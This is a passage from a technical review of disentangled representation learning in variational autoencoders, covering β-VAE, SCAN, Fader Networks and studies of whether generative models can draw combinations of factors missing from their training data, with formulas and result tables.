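*β-VAE* (Higgins, Matthey and colleagues, 2017) changes the VAE objective only by multiplying the divergence by a weight β. Setting β = 1 gives the ordinary VAE. *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (Burgess, Higgins and colleagues, 2018) treats the divergence as an upper bound on the information the code can carry about a picture, so with a larger β the code keeps only information that greatly improves reconstruction.

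A linear example shows why the images lose sharpness. Suppose a factor contributes variance $w^2$ to the pixels, the decoder is linear and the reconstruction loss is half the squared error. If $w^2$ is larger than β, the best encoder uses clouds with $\sigma^2 = \beta/w^2$, and the reconstruction has a squared error of β. If $w^2$ is smaller than β, the coordinate collapses and the factor disappears. Suppose position has $w^2 = 100$ and rotation has $w^2 = 2$. At β = 1 the model reproduces both, each with a squared error of 1. At β = 4 the error in position rises to 4 and rotation disappears.

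Real decoders aren't linear, but Burgess and colleagues saw the same kind of ordering on dSprites. They passed the true factors through a noisy channel and slowly raised its capacity. At 3.1 nats the reconstructions showed only the position of the shape. Size had appeared by 7.3 nats, the kind of shape by 15.4 and rotation by 23.8. A loss that compares pixels favours position because a shape drawn a few pixels off doesn't overlap much of the original.

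They suggest that the same pressure separates the factors. Each factor is best encoded at a different precision, and the encoder can set the width of its clouds only coordinate by coordinate, so it works best when it puts different factors on different coordinates. This can't be the whole explanation, because horizontal and vertical position received equal shares of the capacity in their experiment, yet a beta-VAE usually separates them too.

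To measure disentanglement, Higgins and colleagues generated pairs of dSprites pictures that shared one factor and differed at random in the others. They averaged the absolute differences between the two codes over many pairs and trained a linear classifier to identify the shared factor from the averages. The classifier was right 99.2% of the time with a beta-VAE at β = 4 and 61.6% with an ordinary VAE. But it also reached 84.9% with principal component analysis, a linear method that makes coordinates uncorrelated without trying to match them to factors. A fairly high score is therefore weak evidence that each factor has its own coordinate.

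As β grows, the score rises, then falls when the code has too little capacity to keep the factors separate. Reconstruction quality doesn't help find the best β. *Early Visual Concept Learning with Unsupervised Deep Learning* (Higgins, Matthey and colleagues, 2016), an early version of the work, reported that entangled codes often gave the sharpest reconstructions. The researchers suspected that others had overlooked VAEs' ability to disentangle because they chose their models by reconstruction quality.

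Burgess and colleagues later eased the trade-off by replacing the penalty with $\gamma\,|D_{KL} - C|$ and raising the target $C$ during training. At first the code can hold only the most important factors, and as $C$ rises it can also hold detail.

### From a symbol to a cloud of codes

SCAN's beta-VAE used β = 53 and 32 coordinates. The researchers compared pictures with their reconstructions using another autoencoder's features instead of pixels, so that small objects would not be lost. They also converted the pictures from red, green and blue to hue, saturation and brightness, in which colours change more smoothly. The trained model had separate hue and brightness coordinates for each of the wall, the floor and the object. It still reconstructed some red floors as magenta. The researchers guess that this happened because the model represented the circular range of hues along a line, placing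 two neighbouring colours at opposite ends.

Next they trained a symbol encoder, with the beta-VAE fixed. Its input $y$ is a list of zeros and ones, with a one for each attribute in the request. Its output is a mean and a standard deviation for each of the same 32 coordinates, so a symbol, like a picture, corresponds to a cloud of codes. A symbol decoder turns codes back into symbols. For each pair of a symbol $y$ and an example picture $x$, training maximises

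$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z_y|y)}\big[\log p(y|z_y)\big] - D_{KL}\big(q(z_y|y)\,\|\,p(z_y)\big) - 10\, D_{KL}\big(q(z_x|x)\,\|\,q(z_y|y)\big).$$

The first two terms are the loss of a small VAE for symbols. The last term pulls the symbol's distribution towards the one the image encoder gives for the example picture. The weights here come from the paper's appendix. The main text swaps them, which contradicts its own advice to give the last term the most weight.

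The Kullback–Leibler divergence is not symmetric, and its direction decides what happens to properties the symbol doesn't mention. Take one coordinate, and let the image encoder give example $i$ the mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$. Leaving the other terms aside, the symbol's cloud that minimises the average divergence over the examples has

$$m = \overline{\mu_i}, \qquad s^2 = \overline{\sigma_i^2} + \mathrm{Var}(\mu_i),$$

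where the bars are averages. Suppose the symbol is "cyan wall" and every $\sigma_i$ is 0.1. All the examples have nearly the same code for wall hue, so the symbol's cloud is narrow there, with $s = 0.1$. Their floor hues differ, and if those codes have variance 0.99, then $s = 1$, which is as wide as the prior. The symbol fixes the wall and leaves the floor free.

With the divergence reversed, the best width satisfies $1/s^2 = \overline{1/\sigma_i^2}$. This gives $s = 0.1$ for both coordinates regardless of how much the floors differ, so every request for a cyan wall would produce nearly the same floor.

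Higgins and colleagues taught SCAN "cyan wall" from fifteen pictures, in three sets of five with increasing variety. As coordinates became free, the number of narrow ones fell from six to four and then to two, leaving only wall hue and wall brightness.

To request a white suitcase, the user sets the entries for "white" and "suitcase" to one. The symbol encoder returns a mean and standard deviation for each of 32 coordinates. These distributions are narrow for the object's kind and colour and close to the prior for the rest. The program draws one number per coordinate, and the beta-VAE's decoder renders the result as a room containing a white suitcase. Another draw gives a white suitcase in a room with different colours. Adding "blue wall" to the symbol also narrows the distributions for the wall coordinates. The sampling sometimes goes wrong, and one of the published images for a suitcase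 request shows an ice lolly instead.

### Accuracy and variety

The pictures came from DeepMind Lab, a simulated 3D environment. Each showed a room containing a hat, an ice lolly or a suitcase, and the object, wall and floor could each be any of 16 colours. The researchers count 18,883 possible concepts that specify between one and four of these factors. They trained SCAN on 133 of them with ten pictures each, or 1,330 symbol-image pairs, and tested it on 50 others.

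The evaluation used 64 generated pictures for each concept and a classifier that was 99% accurate on real pictures. The accuracy score is the share of requested factors that the classifier found in the generated pictures. A colour counted as correct if it was among the classifier's top three guesses, since some of the colours are hard even for people to tell apart. The diversity score is the divergence between an even spread over all values of the unrequested factors and the spread the classifier found, so lower is better. It serves here as the test of selectivity because a SCAN request has no starting picture to preserve.

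Two of the baselines, JMVAE and TrELBO, learn a single latent space from pictures and symbols together. The others are versions of SCAN, one with the divergence reversed and three built on more entangled beta-VAEs.

| Model | Accuracy, trained symbols | Accuracy, new symbols | Diversity, trained symbols | Diversity, new symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN (β = 53) | 0.82 | 0.79 | 1.46 | 1.08 |
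| SCAN, reversed divergence | 0.86 | 0.81 | 13.17 | 9.20 |
| SCAN on entangled code, β = 20 | 0.65 | 0.42 | 1.41 | 3.98 |
| SCAN on entangled code, β = 1 | 0.58 | 0.36 | 2.07 | 1.22 |
| SCAN on entangled code, β = 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 5.51 | 1.23 |
| JMVAE | 0.75 | 0.68 | 4.32 | 2.87 |
| TrELBO | 0.81 | 0.69 | 9.41 | 6.86 |

Higgins and colleagues write that SCAN beat every baseline on both measures, but the reversed version was slightly more accurate. The reversed version's pictures hardly varied, as the formula for the width predicts, so SCAN's advantage is that its pictures are both accurate and varied. A good diversity score is weak evidence of variety by itself, because pictures too poor to classify also produce an even spread of guesses. That probably explains the most entangled model's score of 1.23.

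The autoencoder with β = 0.1 best shows the difference between reconstruction and control. It reconstructed the rooms well, but when asked for a property, it drew the right one about as often as chance would. It scored 26% on new symbols, while three random guesses among 16 colours succeed 19% of the time and one guess among three objects succeeds 33% of the time. The researchers found the same on dSprites with symbols such as "left" and "large top", using fewer than 0.01% of the pictures as labelled examples. An autoencoder with β = 0 reconstructed the shapes almost perfectly but produced nothing meaningful on request, while one with β = 12 drew shapes of about the right size in about the right place.

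Part of this failure comes from SCAN's own design. Suppose position $p$ and size $r$ are independent with variance 1, and the code stores $(p+r)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(p-r)/\sqrt{2}$. The codes for "left, any size" then lie along a slanted line, but SCAN's symbol encoder can only output a distribution with a separate width for each coordinate, which cannot follow that line. The closest fit gives each coordinate a variance of about 0.5. Sampling the coordinates independently then gives position a variance of about 0.5, so asking for "left" removes only about half the variance in position. A symbol encoder that could output distributions with correlated coordinates would do better with the same autoencoder. The experiment therefore shows that SCAN needs a disentangled code, but other methods of control may not.

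SCAN also worked on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs with 40 labelled attributes, though the evidence here is mostly sample pictures. The beta-VAE had not learned some attributes, such as sideburns, so no symbol could set them. Setting other attributes also changed properties that weren't requested. Asking for "attractive" tended to produce young white women, a pattern SCAN picked up from the labels. Attribute values in training were only 0 or 1, but setting "pale skin" to values such as −6 or 2 gave a range of skin tones. The faces responded more strongly to positive changes than to negative ones, which suggests poor calibration, and the researchers didn't measure how closely skin tone followed the value.

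### Combining concepts

SCAN can also combine two concepts in the latent space with three operators. AND joins their requirements, so "blue" AND "small" specifies something blue and small. IN COMMON keeps only the requirements both concepts share. IGNORE removes a requirement, so "blue suitcase" IGNORE "suitcase" specifies anything blue.

A small network applies the operators one coordinate at a time. For each coordinate, it takes the two concepts' means and standard deviations and a code for the operator, and returns a new mean and standard deviation. This works only because the factors have separate coordinates. The researchers trained the network on ten instructions per operator, with 20 example pictures each, using the same direction of divergence as before.

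Combining the clouds by an average or weighted sum gave an accuracy of 0.54 on the 50 test concepts, against 0.79 for the trained operators. If "blue" puts object hue at 1.5 and "suitcase" leaves it free around 0, the average is 0.75, which is a different colour. AND has to keep the narrow hue cloud from "blue" and discard the wide one from "suitcase".

With the trained operators, SCAN was as accurate as when it received the same test concepts directly as symbols. The operators reached 0.61 with JMVAE, 0.37 with TrELBO and 0.67 with the reversed version of SCAN. They let a user request concepts for which the user has no symbol, and in some cases combinations that neither part of SCAN saw in training. These results don't show whether a requested concept can override a conflicting prompt or starting picture, because a SCAN request includes neither.

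### What unlabelled pictures leave open

SCAN's success depends on a beta-VAE that happened to give wall colour its own coordinates. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that pictures alone cannot guarantee this. Their theorem covers any prior with a density, at least two coordinates and no dependence between them. For every such prior there are infinitely many invertible functions $f$ with

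$$P(f(z) \le u) = P(z \le u) \ \text{ for all } u, \qquad \frac{\partial f_i}{\partial u_j} \neq 0 \ \text{ for all } i, j$$

almost everywhere. The new code $f(z)$ has exactly the same distribution as the old one, yet each of its coordinates depends on every coordinate of the old code.

Rotating two Gaussian coordinates by 45 degrees is enough to entangle them. If the original coordinates are wall hue and floor hue, changing either number in the rotated code recolours both surfaces. As with the earlier scrambled codes, a decoder that undoes the rotation leaves the reconstruction error unchanged. Here the prior and the distribution of generated pictures are unchanged too, so even unlimited unlabelled data could not show which code is disentangled. The proof also covers priors without rotational symmetry, such as the uniform distribution.

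The theorem allows built-in assumptions that favour one code over another. The beta-VAE has one, since its encoder can't represent slanted clouds. To test how much such assumptions help, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, covering six methods and seven datasets, with 50 random seeds for each setting. The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the remaining 41% was due to the random seed. SCAN's results table gives one figure per setting, so some of the gap between β = 20 and β = 53 may be luck.

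They also found no reliable way to pick the good models without labels. Reconstruction error, the divergence and the VAE objective were not clearly related to disentanglement. Choosing the method and penalty strength with labels on one dataset and reusing them on another did at least as well as a random choice only 59% of the time. A longer version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), also reports that different measures of disentanglement don't always agree.

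SCAN's 1,330 labelled pairs partly address the objection. Once a code has separate coordinates for wall colour, the pairs identify those coordinates and the values that mean cyan. But SCAN uses the pairs only after the beta-VAE has been trained, so they cannot separate factors that the beta-VAE mixed, as the entangled versions show. Someone still has to choose a good beta-VAE, which requires labels or a person who looks at what each coordinate does. Locatello and colleagues recommend that researchers state how much supervision of this kind they use.

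### Supplying the attribute to the decoder

Labels can also determine the coordinate in advance. *Fader Networks* (Lample, Zeghidour and colleagues, 2017) gives the decoder two inputs: the code $E(x)$ of a face and a list $y$ of its attributes, such as glasses or a smile. To edit the face, a user keeps the code and changes the list. The glasses coordinate is an entry in $y$, so nobody has to search for it.

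The decoder may ignore that entry, though, as in the earlier example of the duplicated hue, because the code of a face with glasses normally already contains the glasses. Lample and colleagues therefore trained a classifier to predict the attributes from the code, and trained the encoder to mislead it. For yes-or-no attributes, the encoder and decoder minimise

$$\big\|D(E(x), y) - x\big\|^2 - \lambda \log P\big(1-y \mid E(x)\big),$$

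averaged over the training pictures, where $P$ is the classifier's estimate and $1-y$ is the list with every answer reversed. If the code no longer reveals whether the person wears glasses, the decoder has to use $y$ to draw them correctly. A large λ also strips out other information and blurs the picture, while a small one leaves the attribute in the code and weakens the edits. The researchers started at zero and raised λ slowly over 500,000 training steps, which proved critical.

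They tested the method by reversing one attribute of CelebA faces and asking people what they saw. This tests whether the request can override the starting picture, which always shows the opposite. They compared the method with IcGAN, a generative adversarial network with an added encoder. All figures are percentages.

| Judgement by raters | Open mouth | Smile | Glasses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs that look real | 92.6 | 87.0 | 88.6 |
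| Fader reconstructions that look real | 88.4 | 75.2 | 78.8 |
| Fader edits that look real | 79.0 | 31.4 | 45.3 |
| Fader edits that show the requested value | 66.2 | 97.1 | 76.6 |
| IcGAN reconstructions that show the original value | 88.1 | 91.7 | 86.2 |
| IcGAN edits that show the requested value | 10.1 | 9.9 | 47.5 |

IcGAN preserved the attributes in reconstruction but mostly failed to change them. Raters misjudged about 11% of real photographs for mouth and smile, so IcGAN's 10% success rate on those attributes is what one would expect if the edits did nothing. Fader Networks did far better, but its edits lost some realism. Its smile edits worked 97% of the time, but fewer than a third of them passed for photographs. Raters recognised real smiles only 88.3% of the time, so the edited smiles may have been exaggerated.

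There is less evidence on the other tests. Lample and colleagues did not measure whether the person stayed recognisable and reported only that they saw no problem. They showed faces changing gradually as an attribute moved between and beyond its two training values, but reported no calibration measurements. The method also needs attribute labels for its training pictures, whereas SCAN's autoencoder learned the rooms without labels.

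### What came later

These systems drew small or simple pictures, and image generation has since moved to other architectures, but later work combined their ideas in new ways. *Supervising Variational Autoencoder Latent Representations with Language* (Lu, Marathe and Martin, 2023) compared both ways of using labels on pictures of shapes in 954 named colours. One of its models learns a linear map from the code to a numerical representation of the colour's name, then shifts the code until the map gives the requested colour. The other feeds that representation directly to the decoder. With CLIP as the text encoder, shifting the code scored about 60 and direct input about 80, on a scale where 100 is a perfect colour match. Adding an adversary like the one in Fader Networks brought the score to 82. Larger codes made the colours less accurate, probably because they could carry more undetected information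 about the original colour.

*Closed-Loop Unsupervised Representation Disentanglement with β-VAE Distillation and Diffusion Probabilistic Feedback* (2024) describes a system that combines a beta-VAE with a diffusion model, partly because finding the best β by hand is impractical.

*Controlla* (Murthy, Karimi Monsefi and Ramnath, 2026) uses learned factors to control the emotion on a face. Its encoder takes a picture, a reference picture of the person, a text and a sound clip, and produces one vector for identity and another for emotion. Both vectors go into Stable Diffusion v1.5, a pretrained diffusion generator that stays frozen. The encoder is trained so that the distances between emotion vectors match those on a map of 32 emotional states arranged by pleasantness and intensity. A user changes the expression by moving the emotion vector along the map while keeping the identity vector fixed.

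For people not in the training data, Controlla's faces showed the requested emotion (one of eight) 76.4% of the time. The best competing method, which combines a ControlNet with a generator adapted to the individual person, reached 73.6%. The map contributed little to Controlla's rate, which was 74.3% without it and 73.7% with a random map. It mattered more for smooth transitions between emotions. With only text as input, Controlla reached 72.8%.

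## Variational autoencoders asked for combinations absent from training

Suppose a VAE trains on squares that appear only in the left half of the picture, and on hearts and ellipses that appear everywhere. If its code keeps shape and position in separate coordinates, a user should be able to set one to "square" and the other to "right" and get a square on the right, which no training picture showed. SCAN seemed to do something similar when it drew rooms with new combinations of colours, but its published tests leave unclear which combinations were missing from the autoencoder's training pictures. In *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021) removed chosen combinations from the training data and found that disentangled codes did not help models draw them.

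### Three grades of difficulty

The researchers worked with dSprites and with 3D Shapes, a set of 480,000 computer-drawn pictures of an object in a room. The 3D Shapes pictures vary in floor hue, wall hue, object hue, object shape, object size and viewing angle. For each test the researchers removed some combinations from the training set, trained a model on the rest, and had it reconstruct the pictures they had removed.

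The easiest grade, recombination-to-element, removes a single combination of all the factors from training. The researchers split each of the five dSprites factors into three bins, giving $3^5 = 243$ combinations, and removed the one with small ellipses in the bottom right corner rotated by 120 to 240 degrees. Training still included ellipses in that corner at other angles, and ellipses at the same angles elsewhere.

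Recombination-to-range removes from the training set every picture that combines certain values of some factors, whatever the other factors are. The main example removes squares in the right half of the picture from dSprites. Squares make up a third of that dataset, so this takes out a sixth of it, or 122,880 pictures. In 3D Shapes, the researchers removed oblong objects with hues from cyan to magenta, but kept oblongs in other hues and other shapes in those hues.

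In an extrapolation test, training omits whole values rather than pairings of values, for example every shape in the right half of the picture. A model cannot solve this by recombining familiar values, because the training data contains no shapes in those positions.

### Disentanglement made no difference

Montero and colleagues trained ordinary VAEs, beta-VAEs with β = 8 and β = 12, and FactorVAEs with three strengths of penalty on statistical dependence between the coordinates of the code. They ran each setting with three random seeds and reported the most disentangled run. This choice favours the hypothesis that disentanglement helps, so a negative result is more convincing.

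They measured disentanglement by fitting a regression that predicts each factor from the code. If $C_{ij}$ is the size of the weight that coordinate $i$ has in predicting factor $j$, and there are $J$ factors, the score of the coordinate is

$$d_i = 1 + \sum_{j} P_{ij} \log_J P_{ij}, \qquad P_{ij} = \frac{C_{ij}}{\sum_k C_{ik}}.$$

A coordinate that helps predict only one factor scores 1, and one that helps predict all of them equally scores 0. With five factors, a coordinate that helps predict two of them equally and the rest not at all scores 0.57. A model's D-score is the average of its coordinates' scores, with more weight on coordinates that carry more information about the factors.

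Every model, including the entangled ones, reconstructed the missing ellipses. The beta-VAEs with β = 12 did slightly worse than the others and drew some small ellipses as circles. No model passed the other two grades consistently, and models with higher D-scores did no better.

The D-score did affect how the models failed. When asked for a square on the right, entangled models tended to draw a blob in the correct place, while more disentangled ones drew the most similar shape that had appeared there in training. In the extrapolation test, models drew shapes near the middle of the picture, as far right as shapes had appeared in training. The models drew some of the missing oblongs in 3D Shapes correctly, mostly in cyan, which is close to the green included in training. Magenta oblongs came out worse. This suggests that the models succeed when a missing picture resembles training pictures,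 which would also explain why all of them passed the easiest grade.

### A decoder with the true factor values

Reconstruction tests control only indirectly. When a model redraws a missing square badly, its encoder may have supplied the wrong code, and another code might still produce the right picture. Montero and colleagues therefore also trained a decoder without an encoder. This ground-truth decoder receives the actual factor values as its code, so the code is perfectly disentangled and the user knows which code to enter for each request.

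It still failed on the range and extrapolation tests. Its loss on the missing pictures was lower than the full autoencoders' loss, but the pictures it drew didn't show the missing combination. This is possible because a decoder can lower its loss on 3D Shapes by drawing the floor and walls accurately while getting the object wrong. Deeper convolutional decoders did no better, and *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* (2025) reports a similar failure in decoders that receive exact coordinates.

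### Moving a property from one picture to another

Reproducing pictures may not require a network to learn how factors combine. To test this, Montero and colleagues designed an image composition task. The model receives two pictures and an instruction that names one factor, and must redraw the first picture with that factor taken from the second. Given a heart at the top left, a square at the bottom right and the instruction "shape", the correct output is a square at the top left. One encoder processes both pictures, a small network merges the two codes according to the instruction, and the decoder draws the result.

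The model learned the task on dSprites, and its code became highly disentangled with β = 1. Its losses (lower is better) on new pictures followed the three grades.

| Grade | D-score | Loss in training | Loss on missing combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombination-to-element | 0.96 | 36.6 | 13.7 |
| Recombination-to-range | 0.71 | 50.1 | 346.1 |
| Extrapolation | 0.82 | 31.7 | 19,138.8 |

The two loss columns cover different images, and some images are easier to generate than others, so small differences between the columns mean little. But the sevenfold increase in the range test is too large to dismiss, and the sample outputs show the wrong shapes. Training the model to recombine factors did not enable it to produce combinations it had not trained on.

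### Encoder or decoder

Montero, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Lost in Latent Space*, asked whether the encoder or the decoder causes these failures. The encoder might assign the wrong code to an unfamiliar picture, or the decoder might produce the wrong picture from the right code.

To find out, they needed models in which they knew where each picture's code ought to lie. They returned to the composition task and merged the codes of the two pictures, $z_1$ and $z_2$, by the rule

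$$z_{out} = z_1 \odot (1 - c) + z_2 \odot c.$$

In one version, $c$ is 1 for the requested factor and 0 elsewhere, so the rule copies one coordinate from the second code into the first. The network can then solve the task only if that coordinate holds all the information about the factor and nothing else. Most of these models' D-scores were above 0.95. In another version, the network learns $c$.

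The encoders put the missing combinations in the wrong part of the latent space. The codes for squares on the right shifted and overlapped with the codes for shapes that had appeared on the right in training. The resulting pictures typically showed the wrong shape in the correct position. On MPI3D, a dataset of objects held by a robot arm, the codes shifted less but became more scattered.

Two further experiments tested the encoder separately. In one, the researchers trained encoders to output the true factor values, without a decoder, and the outputs for missing combinations still shifted towards combinations seen in training. In the other, they trained a decoder on all of dSprites, froze it, and trained a new encoder without the squares on the right. The model still drew most of those squares incorrectly, although its decoder had learned to draw them.

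*Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain* (Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) found the same weakness across 17 methods for inferring factors from pictures, based on more than 2,000 trained models. When a factor took a value outside the training distribution, the models tended to predict a value within the training range, but their predictions for the other factors stayed accurate.

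The experiment with the frozen decoder also shows that an autoencoder can reconstruct images poorly even when its decoder can be controlled well. A user who entered the right code could presumably have obtained a square on the right from that decoder, although the autoencoder failed to redraw one. Encoder errors matter for editing existing pictures and for methods like SCAN that learn the meaning of a symbol from the encoder's codes, but they do not limit what the decoder can draw. The failure of the ground-truth decoder is therefore the more serious result for control. The 2022 experiments do not overturn it, because they show that encoders also fail without showing that decoders work.

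### When the models succeeded

All the failures on the three standard datasets involved shape. Montero and colleagues suspected that success depended on whether the two factors being combined affect the same pixels. In dSprites, a pixel at location $p$ is white when $p - t$ lies inside the outline of the shape, where $t$ is the shape's position, so its value depends on shape and position together. If the training images never show a square on the right, the decoder never learns how a square should affect the pixels there. Floor hue and wall hue affect separate pixels, so a model can learn each mapping separately and produce a new pairing without further learning.

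They tested this idea by removing pairs of both kinds. The table gives the mean squared error for one type of model, a Wasserstein autoencoder, using the version that copies a single coordinate. This model resembles a VAE but pushes only the overall distribution of codes towards the prior, not the distribution for each picture.

| Missing combination | Same pixels? | D-score | Training error | Error on missing pictures |
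|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites: squares on the right | Yes | 0.98 | 2.0 | 45.1 |
| 3D Shapes: oblongs in blue and purple | Yes | 0.97 | 7.5 | 224.2 |
| 3D Shapes: certain floor hues with certain wall hues | No | 0.95 | 5.9 | 32.9 |
| MPI3D: cylinders in half of the arm's positions | Yes | 0.98 | 1.6 | 5.2 |
| MPI3D: cylinders and spheres on a salmon background | No | 0.97 | 1.7 | 2.5 |

The error rose much less when the factors affected separate pixels, and the codes of the missing pictures lay where they should. The result for floors and walls is less clear than the others, since the error still rose more than fivefold. In the version that learned $c$, however, it rose only from 5.1 to 6.4, compared with 5.9 to 214.4 for oblongs. Two more elaborate models, one with discrete coordinates for categories such as shape, also failed on the pairs that share pixels.

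Later work gives the idea some support. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) finds that certain pairs of factors are hard across several datasets and suggests that this kind of interaction may be the reason. *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning* (2023) proves that a decoder that draws each object separately and adds the results will draw unseen combinations of objects correctly, provided the data and the learned code meet certain assumptions.

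But VAEs don't always fail when two features affect the same pixels. In *Spatial Broadcast Decoder*, Watters, Matthey and colleagues (2019) trained VAEs on pictures of a single circle, whose horizontal and vertical position jointly determine the pixels, and left out all circles near the middle. Their decoder copies the code to every location in the picture and adds that location's coordinates, so it doesn't have to work out where each pixel is. The encoder gave the missing circles nearly perfect codes, which fit the pattern of the codes for the surrounding circles.

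Montero and colleagues repeated this with the composition task. The loss rose only from 116 to 158 for circles missing from the middle, but from 114 to 4,313 for circles missing from the top right corner. The training images had circles on every side of the middle region, but only below and to the left of the corner. The researchers then added a second shape, so that triangles were missing from the middle but squares were not. The loss rose from 130 to 268, and the codes of the missing triangles drifted. Success also depends, then, on whether the missing region lies between training examples and whether training includes another shape that could take the place of the missing one.

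### Reports of successful recombination

Several studies reached more hopeful conclusions. In their 2016 paper on the beta-VAE, Higgins and colleagues removed about 45% of the combinations in dSprites, including all small squares. A model with β = 4 did well on the missing combinations and clearly beat one with β = 0. Montero and colleagues removed only a sixth, so the amount removed cannot explain the disagreement.

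The two studies measured different things. Higgins and colleagues gave the encoder pairs of pictures that differed in one factor (horizontal position, vertical position, scale or rotation) and used a linear classifier to identify that factor from the change in the code. An encoder that could not distinguish small squares from small ellipses could still get a perfect score, because shape was not one of the factors tested and the classifier had to identify only the factor, not its value. The test used no generated pictures, so it gives no evidence about control.

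Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2021), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, trained 4,260 image models, many of them on data in which two factors rise and fall together. In one version of 3D Shapes, they tied object size to viewing angle. They put both factors on the same scale and used a bell curve to make pairs less likely the more the two values differed. A narrower curve makes the correlation stronger, and when it is narrow, large objects practically never appear at small angles. The researchers took the most disentangled of 180 models trained with the strongest correlation and had it reconstruct pictures of large objects at small angles. It succeeded, even though two of its coordinates each mixed size with angle. The codes of the training pictures formed part of a grid, and the codes of the new pictures extended it.

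This is direct evidence that a decoder can draw combinations absent from training, even without a disentangled code. The evidence is narrow, though, because it consists of a handful of published reconstructions from one model, with no error rate reported. Size and angle also have a natural order, so a network can continue a trend from the training data, whereas no trend leads from ellipses and hearts to squares. A natural order may not be necessary, since Träuble and colleagues saw codes extrapolate sensibly even when one of the correlated factors was object colour, but none of their correlated pairs included shape.

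When a code mixes size and angle, changing size alone is awkward, but a few labels can remove much of the mixing. With 100 labelled pictures, a linear regression reduced the measured entanglement of the two from 0.38 to 0.17, compared with about 0.08 for uncorrelated pairs.

Mahon, Shah and Lukasiewicz (2023), in *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics*, object that the 2021 study judged codes by the pixels of the decoded pictures. They removed all pictures with a given combination of shape and size, trained the models, and then used a classifier to predict shape and size from the encoder's codes. For a beta-VAE, after a correction for guessing, the classifier got both factors right for 0% of the removed pictures on dSprites, 15% on 3D Shapes and 2% on MPI3D. When the test pictures were chosen at random instead, it got both right for between 89% and almost 100% of them.

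These results agree with the 2022 finding that encoders fail. But Mahon and colleagues also found that more disentangled models did better, with a correlation of 0.85 for one of their own measures of disentanglement and 0.11 to 0.57 for most established ones. The correlation depends heavily on 3D Shapes, because accuracy on the other two datasets was mostly close to chance. It also doesn't contradict the result for the ground-truth decoder, because it concerns encoders. *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) still describes the relation between disentanglement and generalisation as unclear.

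In other cases the encoder seems to work and the decoder fails. Montero, Bowers and Malhotra (2024), in *Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation*, tested Slot Attention, a model with a separate code for each object. It successfully drew the missing blue and purple oblongs. When the researchers removed half of the heart's rotations from training, the model seemed to recognise both shape and angle but drew the heart badly. They suspected that the notch at the top of a heart, turned to a new angle, is a local detail the decoder has never been trained to draw.

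To check this, they built a dataset from the twelve pentominoes, shapes made of five joined squares. All pentominoes have straight edges and right angles, so a missing rotation of one shape contains few local details that the others lack. A simplified version of the model drew the missing rotations well, with an error of 2.2 compared with 10.6 for a Wasserstein autoencoder. The decoder could draw the right shape even though a classifier could identify it from the code in only 50% of the missing cases, compared with 98% for familiar combinations. Each experiment used a single random seed, although preliminary runs with several seeds had shown little variation.

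### What this means for coverage

Some of the disagreement between the studies comes from differences in what each removed and measured. Models do best when the missing pictures lie between training examples, when the factors affect separate pixels, or when the decoder was trained on all the local details it needs. They do worst when a shape has to appear in a place where the training pictures showed only other shapes. The number of missing pictures predicts the outcome less well, since the circle experiments gave opposite results for the middle and the corner.

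An overall success rate can hide such a gap in coverage. A decoder could draw every training combination perfectly but never draw a square in the right half of the picture. It would still succeed on 83% of requests spread evenly over dSprites. To measure coverage, evaluators need to know which combinations were missing from training and score requests for them separately.

VAE training works against generating combinations absent from the data. Träuble and colleagues prove that if two factors are correlated in the data and the prior treats coordinates as independent, a model that fits the data perfectly cannot be disentangled. If size and angle had separate coordinates, random codes would often pair large objects with small angles, and the model would assign probability to pictures that the data lack. A model that matches the training distribution exactly never generates those pictures when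 its codes are sampled from the prior, so any ability to generate them must come from the architecture or additional supervision.

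## A decoder given perfect coordinates

The decoder that Montero and colleagues trained received the true factor values but still failed on combinations missing from its training data. Its pictures of shapes and coloured rooms make it hard to see what went wrong between the code and the pixels. *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, by Liang, Qian, Ziyin and Fiete, runs the same kind of test on much simpler pictures. Each shows one blurred dot, and the decoder receives the dot's exact column $x$ and row $y$.

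### One dot, two coordinates

The pictures are greyscale squares, 28 pixels on a side in the typical set-up. The darkness of a dot at pixel $(p, q)$ is a product of two terms,

$$e^{-(p-x)^2/s^2} \cdot e^{-(q-y)^2/s^2},$$

where $s$ sets the dot's width. The first term alone would draw a vertical stripe at column $x$, and the second a horizontal stripe at row $y$. A decoder that had learned to draw the two stripes and multiply them could put a dot anywhere.

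To test for this, the researchers trained the decoder without any dots centred in a square region in the middle of the picture. In other runs, they instead left out a region of the same area in a corner. The training images still included dots in every column and every row, so only some combinations of column and row were missing.

The experiments used four ways of encoding the coordinates. A one-hot code has one unit per column and activates only the unit for the correct column. A local-bump code also partly activates the neighbouring units. A positional code spreads each coordinate over many units in a fixed pattern, and a ramp code uses a single unit whose activity rises with the coordinate. All four use separate units for $x$ and $y$, so the input is perfectly disentangled. The main decoder was a small convolutional network with four layers and about 315,000 parameters.

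No encoding enabled the networks to draw correct dots throughout the held-out region. Some networks drew them correctly just inside its edge, where a dot overlaps those in the training pictures, but drew several dots instead of one further in. A network of fully connected layers failed similarly.

### Superposed training pictures

The positions of the extra dots suggest that they come from training pictures that share a column or row with the requested dot. Suppose a user requests a dot at column 14, row 14, in the middle of the held-out square. Some training pictures have a dot in column 14, above or below the square. Others have one in row 14, to the left or right of the square. The network's output looks like several of these pictures laid on top of each other.

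The researchers describe the output for a held-out position as approximately

$$D(x, y) \approx D(x, \bar y) + D(\bar x, y),$$

where $D$ is the decoder and $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ are the averages of the column and row codes over all training pictures. The first term combines the requested column with a blend of all rows, and the second combines the requested row with a blend of all columns. The decoder adds where it should multiply.

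They checked this by measuring how similar each held-out output is to the network's outputs at training positions. If the decoder superposes pictures that share a coordinate, the similarity should follow

$$K = \kappa_x + \kappa_y - \kappa_x \kappa_y,$$

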